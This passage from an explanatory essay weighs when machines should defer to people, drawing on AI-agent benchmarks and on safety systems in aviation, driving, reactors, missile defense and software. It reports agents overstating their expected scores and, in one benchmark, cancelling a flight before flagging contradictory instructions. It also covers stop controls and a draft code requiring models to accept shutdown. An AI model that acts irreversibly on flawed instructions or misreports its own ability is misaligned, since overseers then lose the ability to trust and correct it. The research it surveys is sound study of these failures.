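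Ren and colleagues state this assumption and also assume that the person answers faithfully. The robotaxi on East Oltorf Street asked a person and got a wrong answer. Conformal prediction therefore works best for ambiguous requests of a familiar kind.

### Keeping the exits open

A detector may raise the alarm in time but leave too little time for an answer. Sinha and colleagues measured how long each step took for a small drone. The table adds the distance the drone would travel during each step at 2.5 meters per second, its average speed in their simulation.

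| Step | Average time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the objects in view | 0.025 seconds | 6 centimeters |
| Computing the embedding, small model | 0.028 seconds | 7 centimeters |
| Computing the embedding, larger model | 0.32 seconds | 80 centimeters |
| Step-by-step reasoning by GPT-3.5 | 3.1 seconds | 8 meters |
| Step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4 | 18.9 seconds | 47 meters |

Their solution combines a fast detector with a slow reasoner. While nothing is wrong, the controller plans a normal path and a path to at least one fallback, such as landing in a field or a parking lot. When the detector flags an anomaly, a language model starts assessing whether it is dangerous. Meanwhile, the drone follows a stretch shared by all the available fallback paths, so it can still reach any of them when the answer arrives. In practice, it slows down and descends. Lamport's driver did much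 the same by slowing down before choosing a side of the tree.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing place the language model chose. It did so in 23% of cases with a planner that ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that looked for a fallback only after a danger had been confirmed.

These figures don't measure whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of what an air taxi encountered, GPT-4 correctly ordered a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and needlessly ordered one for 10% of harmless ones. Current models would probably do better.

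The design also needs an upper limit on how long the answer takes. The simulation assumed 1.5 seconds, far less than the time GPT-4 needed in the hardware test. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if the limit passes without an answer. If the answer must come from a person with a queue of requests, there may be no reliable limit. The fallbacks must also suit the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that even stopping can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

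### The price of sensitivity

A more sensitive detector misses fewer new hazards but sends more routine scenes to a person. Sinha and colleagues' driving simulations make it possible to estimate both. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a new hazard, and the detectors perform as they did in the simulator.

| Detector | New hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 11 | about 10,000 |
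| GPT-4V, answering at once | 3 | about 27,000 |
| Novelty score from images, familiar routes | 14 | about 5,000 |
| Novelty score from images, unfamiliar routes | 1 | about 57,000 |
| Novelty score from a correct list of objects | 5 | about 5,000 |

Having GPT-4V answer immediately instead of reasoning first catches eight more hazards but adds about 17,000 false alarms, or roughly 2,100 for each extra hazard. That is worthwhile only if missing a hazard is more than about 2,100 times as bad as asking a needless question. At 30 seconds per alarm, the work for remote staff would rise from 84 hours to 226. Lowering the threshold of a single detector also catches more hazards but raises more false alarms.

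Better information can reduce both kinds of error. The detector in the last row does well on both, but the researchers gave it a correct list of the objects in each scene, which a real car has to produce itself.

Even with this detector, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. A worker who has approved fifty harmless scenes in a row may well approve the next one without checking it properly. A slow model could screen the alarms first. If it performed as GPT-4 did in the air-taxi test, it would pass on about 85 of the 95 real alarms and 500 of the 5,000 false ones. The staff would have almost 90% fewer alarms to check, but the system would miss about 15 hazards instead of 5.

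### How well current models judge themselves

General AI models might not need a separate detector if they could judge their own limits. Some now do this well on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from autumn 2026, measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one, rather than declining or answering in part. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22% of all questions wrong, which makes its rate about 69%.

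Restraint on factual questions doesn't seem to carry over to long projects. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. The models had example cases to work with but were scored on hidden ones. When asked to forecast their scores, all 14 overestimated, by an average of 21 points out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon overestimated the most, by 40 points. The models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the score 80% of the time, but did so in only 55% of runs.

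Two of the tasks come close to testing new situations, because the solutions had to work on machines or in regions missing from the example data. The models predicted scores 15 to 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, so they allowed for some effect from the change in conditions, but the actual drop was 67 to 70 points.

In half of all runs, the agent noted that its work might not generalize, yet its forecasts were as inflated as in the other runs. Telling agents to check each change more carefully didn't raise their scores. Cole and colleagues think the agents' checks were too similar to the example cases to reveal what would go wrong in others.

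The agents were much better at comparing their own attempts, and on average the version they submitted scored within two points of their best. Mirsky and colleagues point to research on metacognition that separates how confident someone says they are from how well they can tell their right judgments from their wrong ones. The engineering agents had a fair amount of that second ability, but Chow's rule also requires the confidence level to be accurate.

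Estimates that models make before starting work are also too high. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a computing task and estimated their chance of solving it. GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 points too high. On a harder set of tasks, all the models' estimates fell, but by less than their success rates did.

Asking a model about its weaknesses in general may not help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own tendencies with their behavior, and found that leading models' descriptions were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. When the leading models predicted their own answers to particular test items, the predictions fit smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the leading models' behavior. The leading models seem to base their predictions on knowledge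 of how AI assistants usually behave.

### How often agents stop to ask

An overconfident agent will also ask too rarely. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person gave a detail only when asked about it. With all the details given, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5–39%. On the programming tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

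Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where its questions covered 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex covered 14%. Success fell partly because a single missed gap fails the whole task. An agent that notices each of four gaps 60% of the time will notice all four only 13% of the time. Still, a plan that relies on an agent's questions needs them to cover far more than 61% of the gaps.

Agents sometimes carry on after receiving a warning sign. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair was sound, and the other contained a single flaw, such as conflicting records, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the sound tasks and held back in 59% of the flawed ones. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the flaw emerged only during the work,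 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned evidence of it. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

A detector wouldn't have helped much in those cases unless something made the agent act on its signal. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and there are stronger ones now, but more capable models hadn't reliably shown more restraint. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse.

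Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in everyday use, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The data don't show how many questions it should have asked but didn't.

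How well a model asks questions depends at least partly on its training. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. Its questions and success rate improved, and the gains carried over from one type of task to the other.

### How much of the objection survives

The value of asking depends on what share of new situations the machine recognizes. In the earlier novel case, where the machine errs 40% of the time and the person 2%, the expected loss is 12 if the machine asks and gets an answer in 20 seconds, and 40 if it acts alone. A machine that recognizes 95% of such situations has an average loss of 13.4, close to the minimum of 12. The average loss rises to 23.5 at 59%, the rate at which Liu and colleagues' agents held back, and to 30.2 at 35%, about the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about in the programming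 tasks.

The real losses may be higher, because this calculation assumes that the machine errs equally often in the situations it recognises as new and in those it doesn't. It probably errs more often in the ones it doesn't recognise, since they include those where it is confident and wrong.

The objection is much weaker for rare cases of a known kind, because engineers can collect examples, set a threshold and measure how often the machine fails to ask. Unforeseen combinations are harder to detect, since each part may look familiar, but a detector that compares whole scenes will catch some of them. Nobody can promise a detection rate for events of a new kind, because there are no examples to measure it on. A detector may still flag such an event because it resembles nothing in the detector's records.

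People who watch for what the machine misses also miss things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve people worked with a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

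Designers of software agents can also require approval for certain actions, however confident the machine is. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, so requiring approval for all of those would mean about eight questions per thousand actions. The models can't be relied on to identify these actions themselves, since Liu and colleagues found that they held back no more often when an action would change something than when the task only called for a report. A separate program would have to enforce the rule, and its designers would have to list the irreversible actions in advance. A car in traffic can't do the same, because almost any movement may become impossible to undo within seconds.

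## How designers divide authority between people and machines

Designers can settle in advance who decides by requiring an agent to get approval before any irreversible action. Nobody then has to rely on the machine to recognize a situation it can't handle. Engineers in older industries have worked with such rules for decades. Each rule depends on how much time there is and which mistakes the designers would rather risk, and several changed after people died.

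### Fighter jets that pull up on their own

In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, in another aircraft, could only radio him to recover. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the jet rolled upright by itself, climbed and leveled off, as Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*.

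The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it flies the escape maneuver and then hands control back. Its designers gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

Designers put preventing collisions last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon turn off a system that kept pulling them up. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a study for the US aviation regulator, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report that pilots of small civilian aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that go off needlessly. Auto GCAS therefore acts at the last moment, when it is least likely to interfere with something the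 pilot meant to do. The pilot can also override it.

A fighter can wait that long because it can pull out at 5 g. Autopilots in ordinary aircraft generally stay below 2 g, so a civilian version would have to act earlier, when the pilot may still be about to turn away. In test flights, LeClair and colleagues found that acting earlier matters less if the computer evaluates several escape routes.

LeClair and colleagues propose that the system's chance of avoiding the ground must exceed an average pilot's chance at the same moment. If one in 1,000 average pilots would crash from that position, a system that failed less often would be an improvement, although standard guidance would reject equipment that fails catastrophically so often. This is close to the earlier rule for deadlines, in which the size of the harm cancels out. They warn that their argument covers only systems that step in when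 disaster is already likely, not automation in general.

They also count crashes that the system causes. If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system, and with it eight of them still crash and it causes two other crashes, the risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement on average, but the effect differs between pilots. An unconscious pilot is certain to react too late, while an alert pilot who is flying low deliberately needs no help and bears only the risk of a false intervention. The override protects the alert pilot from that risk without reducing the unconscious pilot's protection.

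Testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Neither total includes needless pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent.

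The system worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of a flawed analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, redid the analysis and included flying hours. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. F-16s began to get the system about two decades after it first worked, and it would probably have saved some of the pilots who died in between.

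Systems that prevent collisions between aircraft have more time, and they use it to increase their authority in steps. ACAS X, a newer family of these systems described in a NASA paper by Smith (2023), gives suggestions about 90 seconds before the closest approach and commands a specific maneuver at about 30 seconds.

### Brakes that act for the driver

Automatic emergency braking is the most common machine with this kind of authority. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study of 98 million vehicles by a partnership of carmakers and the US government. Cars with the system had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it, and newer models did slightly better than older ones. The version for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 9%, according to the partnership itself (PARTS, 2025).

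Some of the best evidence on false interventions comes from trucks. In May 2023 NHTSA began investigating 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked for nothing, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, and drivers of other trucks have blamed shadows from overpasses and guardrails on curves. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after braking falsely. Land Line belongs to a truckers' association that opposes a mandate, and 18 complaints don't give a rate. But false braking does more harm in an 80,000-pound truck on snow than in a car on a dry street, so a truck should need stronger evidence than a car before it brakes.

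Regulators are now arguing about how early the car should act. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out a US rule that would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph without help from the driver. The rule also covers braking for pedestrians and warnings to the driver. It includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars.

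On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in NHTSA's tests, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The carmakers' association says the standard would make cars brake erratically. This concern is reasonable at high speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A fast car has to start braking while an attentive driver could still steer around the obstacle, so the computer has to infer what the driver intends.

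NHTSA earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. On that estimate, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, unless the carmakers are right that nobody can meet the standard yet.

### One second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each time it discarded its record of her movement and started predicting her path afresh. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

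The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no action for the next second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because the software raised too many false alarms, and they didn't want the car to brake hard for each one. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over.

By then the car was travelling at just over 40 mph, or about 60 feet per second. Braking hard at once would have roughly halved the speed of the impact, though it would not have stopped the car in time. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the design didn't allow full braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

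Delaying a decision to reduce false alarms is sound in principle, and Auto GCAS does it too. But Auto GCAS waits until the last moment at which its maneuver will still work, while Uber's system always waited one second, however little time was left. One second is also less than a driver needs to start braking for something unexpected, even while watching the road, and the driver in Tempe had been looking down at her phone.

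The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with it switched on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the rest. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that Volvo's simpler system would have done better than Uber's more sophisticated one, which delayed braking to wait for confirmation. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

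### The first half hour at a reactor

Nuclear engineers accept false interventions much more readily. If pressure, temperature or power goes outside its limits, the protection system drops the control rods into the reactor in a few seconds, without needing anyone's approval. A needless shutdown loses the owner a day or more of electricity sales and puts some strain on the equipment, but failing to shut down when necessary could destroy the reactor.

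Designers can reduce both false shutdowns and missed shutdowns by using several sensors. In a common arrangement, four independent channels measure the same quantity, and the reactor shuts down if any two signal a problem. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a real problem 1% of the time. A false shutdown then requires at least two channels to raise false alarms at once, which happens about once in 1,700 cases. A missed shutdown requires at least three channels to miss the same problem, which happens about once in 250,000. These figures assume that the channels fail independently.

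After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, so people or machines must keep cooling it. Regulators therefore limit how soon a safety analysis may assume that operators will act. In Germany and Britain the traditional figure is 30 minutes, and automatic systems must be enough until then. A US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets times that vary with the type of accident and the number of steps the operators must take. Operators may act earlier, but the designer can't assume that they will, or that they'll act correctly.

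The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 shows why. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and the emergency cooling pumps started on their own about two minutes later. But a valve had stuck open and was letting water out. Misleading instruments convinced the operators that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the pumps, and about half the core melted. Water kept escaping for over two hours, until a supervisor who had just come in worked out what was wrong and had the leak shut off.

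People undid a correct automatic action, and a newcomer later found a fault that the instruments had not shown. Half an hour would not have been enough for the first crew, who were still wrong after far longer.

Afterwards, US plants rewrote their emergency procedures. Operators previously had to identify the accident before following the steps for it. Under the new procedures, they start from symptoms, such as falling water level or rising pressure, and follow steps to correct them even if they don't know the cause. This is one of the few methods in any industry aimed directly at novel situations. It can work in them because even a new kind of accident has to threaten the fuel through too little water or too much heat.

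Newer reactors also give operators more time to act. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power, using gravity and natural circulation. But the extra time helps only if operators can still monitor and control the plant. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and knocked out most of the power, and operators resorted to car batteries to read their instruments.

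### Missiles and friendly aircraft

In missile defense, people can die if a system fires when it shouldn't or fails to fire when it should. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on, without approving each shot.

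US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself twice, before development and before the military fields it. It exempts certain systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A person must supervise these systems and be able to halt them, and their targets must be objects such as missiles rather than people. More generally, if a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator.

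An accident involving the Patriot, a ground-based air-defense system, showed how hard it is to supervise an automated weapon. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of the jet's crew. The software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the jet's identification signal wasn't getting through. A British inquiry found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the operators' training had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

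Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that after the first incident crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The standby order had seemed to restore human control, but the system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready, before anyone had decided to shoot.

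In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile system. The army had designed the system to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it engaged nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, although an error rate of about one in 20,000 would be superb for most classifiers. The board recommended more operator involvement.

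That advice makes sense when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In the attack the Patriot was designed for, the reverse might be true, and the same human involvement might be fatal. The right division of authority therefore depends on conditions that change during a war, and someone has to notice the change and reset the system.

### Approval rules for software agents

Most software agents have an easier problem, because little happens while they wait. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the agents in use or on trial, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, for example by preparing doctors' requests for insurance approval. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took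 at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The researchers recruited the sample largely through their own networks, and agents have become much more capable since. The question also concerned how long users would wait for the agent, and someone willing to wait five minutes for a result may be less willing to wait over a weekend for a colleague's approval. But if the work would otherwise take a person days, even a slow approval leaves the user better off.

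When there is time to consult a person, designers can ask which actions warrant it. Singapore's framework for AI agents names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behavior, and limits set by the user. Of these, only unusual behavior requires a way to detect novelty.

OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, used three degrees of control: it asked for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watched, and declined some risky tasks altogether. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a finer scale for banks, in which an agent's tier depends partly on who takes over when it can't continue. In one tier, an agent that monitors trading closes minor alerts itself and passes anything unfamiliar to a person. Hsu and colleagues say the risk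 in that tier lies in the handover. In the tier above, nobody approves individual actions, but separate software blocks any action outside fixed limits and the system falls back to a safe state by itself.

Another approach is to make more actions reversible. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. This works well for changes to files and settings, but not for an email that a customer has already read. A program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a person has time to cancel them.

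The stop control also has to work when the agent is misbehaving. Singapore's guidance puts it on a separate system that the agent can't alter. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code under which Microsoft's models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around their rules. Microsoft hasn't yet trained models on the draft, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

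In most office work, failing a task is a fallback that does little harm, because a person can try again the next day. Stopping halfway can do more harm. If an agent stops after taking money from one account and before paying it into another, it has followed its rules, but the money is in neither account. Databases have long avoided this with transactions, which either complete in full or leave everything as it was. Agents need something similar if failure is to be their standard fallback. A strict rule will also sometimes block the right action in a situation its writers didn't foresee, but the opposite policy would let a model break rules whenever it judges the situation exceptional, and models are not yet good at judging that.

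### Approvals that become routine

The more often an agent asks people for approval, the less attention they pay. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both told US officials in 2026 that users who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without looking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also erodes the skills needed to supervise them, much as Bainbridge predicted for automation in general. They object that the burden falls almost entirely on users, who have to check the agent's work while pursuing their own goals. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI. The drop in attention is better established than the loss of skills.

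A user can catch more of an agent's mistakes when the agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A user who has to approve all 1,000 soon stops reading and catches 30% of the harmful ones, which is three. If the agent asks only about the 50 most consequential actions, these might include seven of the harmful ones. A user with time to read all 50 requests carefully might catch 90% of those, or about six. The three harmful actions outside the 50 would go ahead without review, so the result depends on choosing the right 50.

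Anthropic found that experienced users of its programming agent approved more actions automatically than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from being "in the loop", approving individual actions, to being "on the loop", monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Whether they caught more errors is unclear, because the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors they missed.

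Hsu and colleagues would treat the claim that human approval keeps a person in control as one that evidence can disprove. If the logs show that people accept requests by reflex, the bank can no longer make that claim. The bank could test for this by slipping in a few requests that ought to be refused. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. Mitchell and colleagues favor deliberate pauses that make users think, rotating the people who supervise, and training them to recognize their own fatigue. All of this takes time, and companies that bought agents to save time will be tempted to skip it.

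### Where software can't wait

Five of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied had to respond in real time, including voice agents, which must keep up with a conversation. A bank has milliseconds to accept or decline a card payment, so software decides within fixed rules and the customer can complain later. A wrong refusal is embarrassing but reversible, and the bank can usually refund a wrong acceptance.

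When trading software fails, a slow human response can be expensive. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Before trading opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. An automatic limit on losses could have stopped the program without diagnosing the fault.

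Cyber defenders often have little time to respond to an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that use AI agents, which it described as faster and cheaper than before rather than new in kind, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Malicious software can spread through a company while the person on call is still logging in, so defensive programs often disconnect a suspicious laptop at once and leave the investigation to people. If the program was wrong, one employee loses an hour. Disconnecting a hospital's whole network on the same evidence could delay treatment, so the case for asking a person first is much stronger.

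Fast defenses can also fail in many places at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its customers' computers installed such updates automatically so that they could recognize new attacks quickly. By the time the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Sending the update to a small share of computers first would have delayed protection by a few minutes or hours and prevented most of the damage. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover autonomous cyber operations.

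### What the designs have in common

| System | Time available | Who acts first | Error the designers would rather risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance | A few seconds | Machine, at the last moment | Acting too late |
| Emergency braking | One or two seconds | Machine, if the driver hasn't braked | Braking too late or not at all |
| Reactor shutdown | Seconds | Machine | Shutting down needlessly |
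| Reactor cooling, later on | Half an hour to days | Operators | Slow diagnosis |
| Missile defense | Seconds to about a minute | Machine or crew, depending on the mode | Depends on the attack expected |
| Isolating a suspicious laptop | Seconds to minutes | Machine | Disconnecting a healthy one |
| Most software agents | Minutes to days | A person, for consequential actions | Delay or a failed task |

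When there are only seconds to act, designers give the machine authority over one or two actions they worked out in advance, such as pulling an aircraft up, braking, or inserting a reactor's control rods. None of these systems has to understand the whole situation. People make the decisions that allow time to think and those that could cause irreversible harm. Designers then try to leave more decisions to people by adding time. For example, a reactor can cool itself for three days, an email system can wait ten minutes before sending a message, and a car can slow down near a school.

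How readily a machine intervenes depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Reactors shut down automatically on fairly slight evidence because an unnecessary shutdown mostly just costs money. Automatic systems in cars and fighter jets intervene as late as possible because needless braking or climbing can hurt someone.

### Where the pattern breaks down

The pattern supports both machine and human control when time is short and the harm is irreversible. A Patriot crew has a minute to decide, which is a reason to give the machine authority, but a missile can't be called back once fired, which is a reason to give it to a person. Directive 3000.09 resolves the conflict by limiting the exemption to supervised defense against objects. That is a reasonable compromise, but a crewed aircraft can be treated as an object if no one considers the people aboard.

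Narrow authority can also be unsafe. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a program that pushed the nose down in certain conditions, relying on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and the program pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds, but they faced several alarms at once, and the first crew's manuals didn't mention the program. The revised version compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't overpower the pilots. A designer who put "do no harm" first, as the makers of Auto GCAS did, would have been more likely to insist on those limits from the start.

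Some critics fear that urgency will become an excuse for letting machines decide. If machines may act alone whenever there is no time for a person to decide, companies and armies have a reason to build systems that leave no time. Hill and Gerras expect rival militaries to race in this way. A regulator can reject the excuse when designers create the time pressure themselves, as firms do when they trade faster than people can follow.

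The most serious gap in this pattern is in situations that are both urgent and new. The pattern assigns urgent decisions to the machine when the right action is known, but in a new kind of situation the right action isn't known. Designers can only choose a fallback that does limited harm in as many situations as possible. Braking is often a good one for a car, but Cruise's choice of pulling over was disastrous when a pedestrian was under the car. The symptom-based procedures at reactors are probably the best model, because they protect a few vital functions whatever caused the problem. They work because a reactor has only a few such functions, which is less true of driving on a city street.

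### Who answers for an automatic error

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little to prevent the complacency that comes from watching automation. People do this kind of monitoring badly, according to research on vigilance, yet Uber had designed its software to wait a second for the driver to act.

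The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. If she is right, keeping a person in the loop may serve the company even when it doesn't make the system safer. The term shouldn't be used to excuse every operator, since Vasquez was streaming a television show. But judging an operator fairly also requires considering whether an attentive person in that seat could have done what the design required.

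In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different worry, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns its behavior, its makers may be unable to predict a harmful action and its operator unable to prevent it. It then seems unfair to blame either, and punishing the machine is pointless. The argument is strongest in novel situations, because nobody foresaw them. It is much weaker for the Tempe crash, because engineers had chosen the one-second delay and could have worked out its consequences beforehand.

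The law can decide who pays even when nobody deserves blame. International nuclear conventions make a plant's operating company liable for accidents whether or not it was at fault, so victims don't have to prove who made the mistake. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorized company answerable instead. In a small case that year, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

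Liability rules also affect how designers set the threshold for acting. The maker is an obvious defendant if a truck brakes for a shadow and jackknifes, but the driver usually takes most of the blame if the truck fails to brake and hits a stopped car. A maker that considers only its own liability will therefore build a machine that intervenes too rarely, even when earlier braking would save more people than it hurt. Holding makers liable for harmful inaction too would correct this, but it would discourage them from offering safety features that no law requires. Mandatory standards such as the US braking rule avoid that problem, provided regulators test for needless interventions as strictly as for missed ones.
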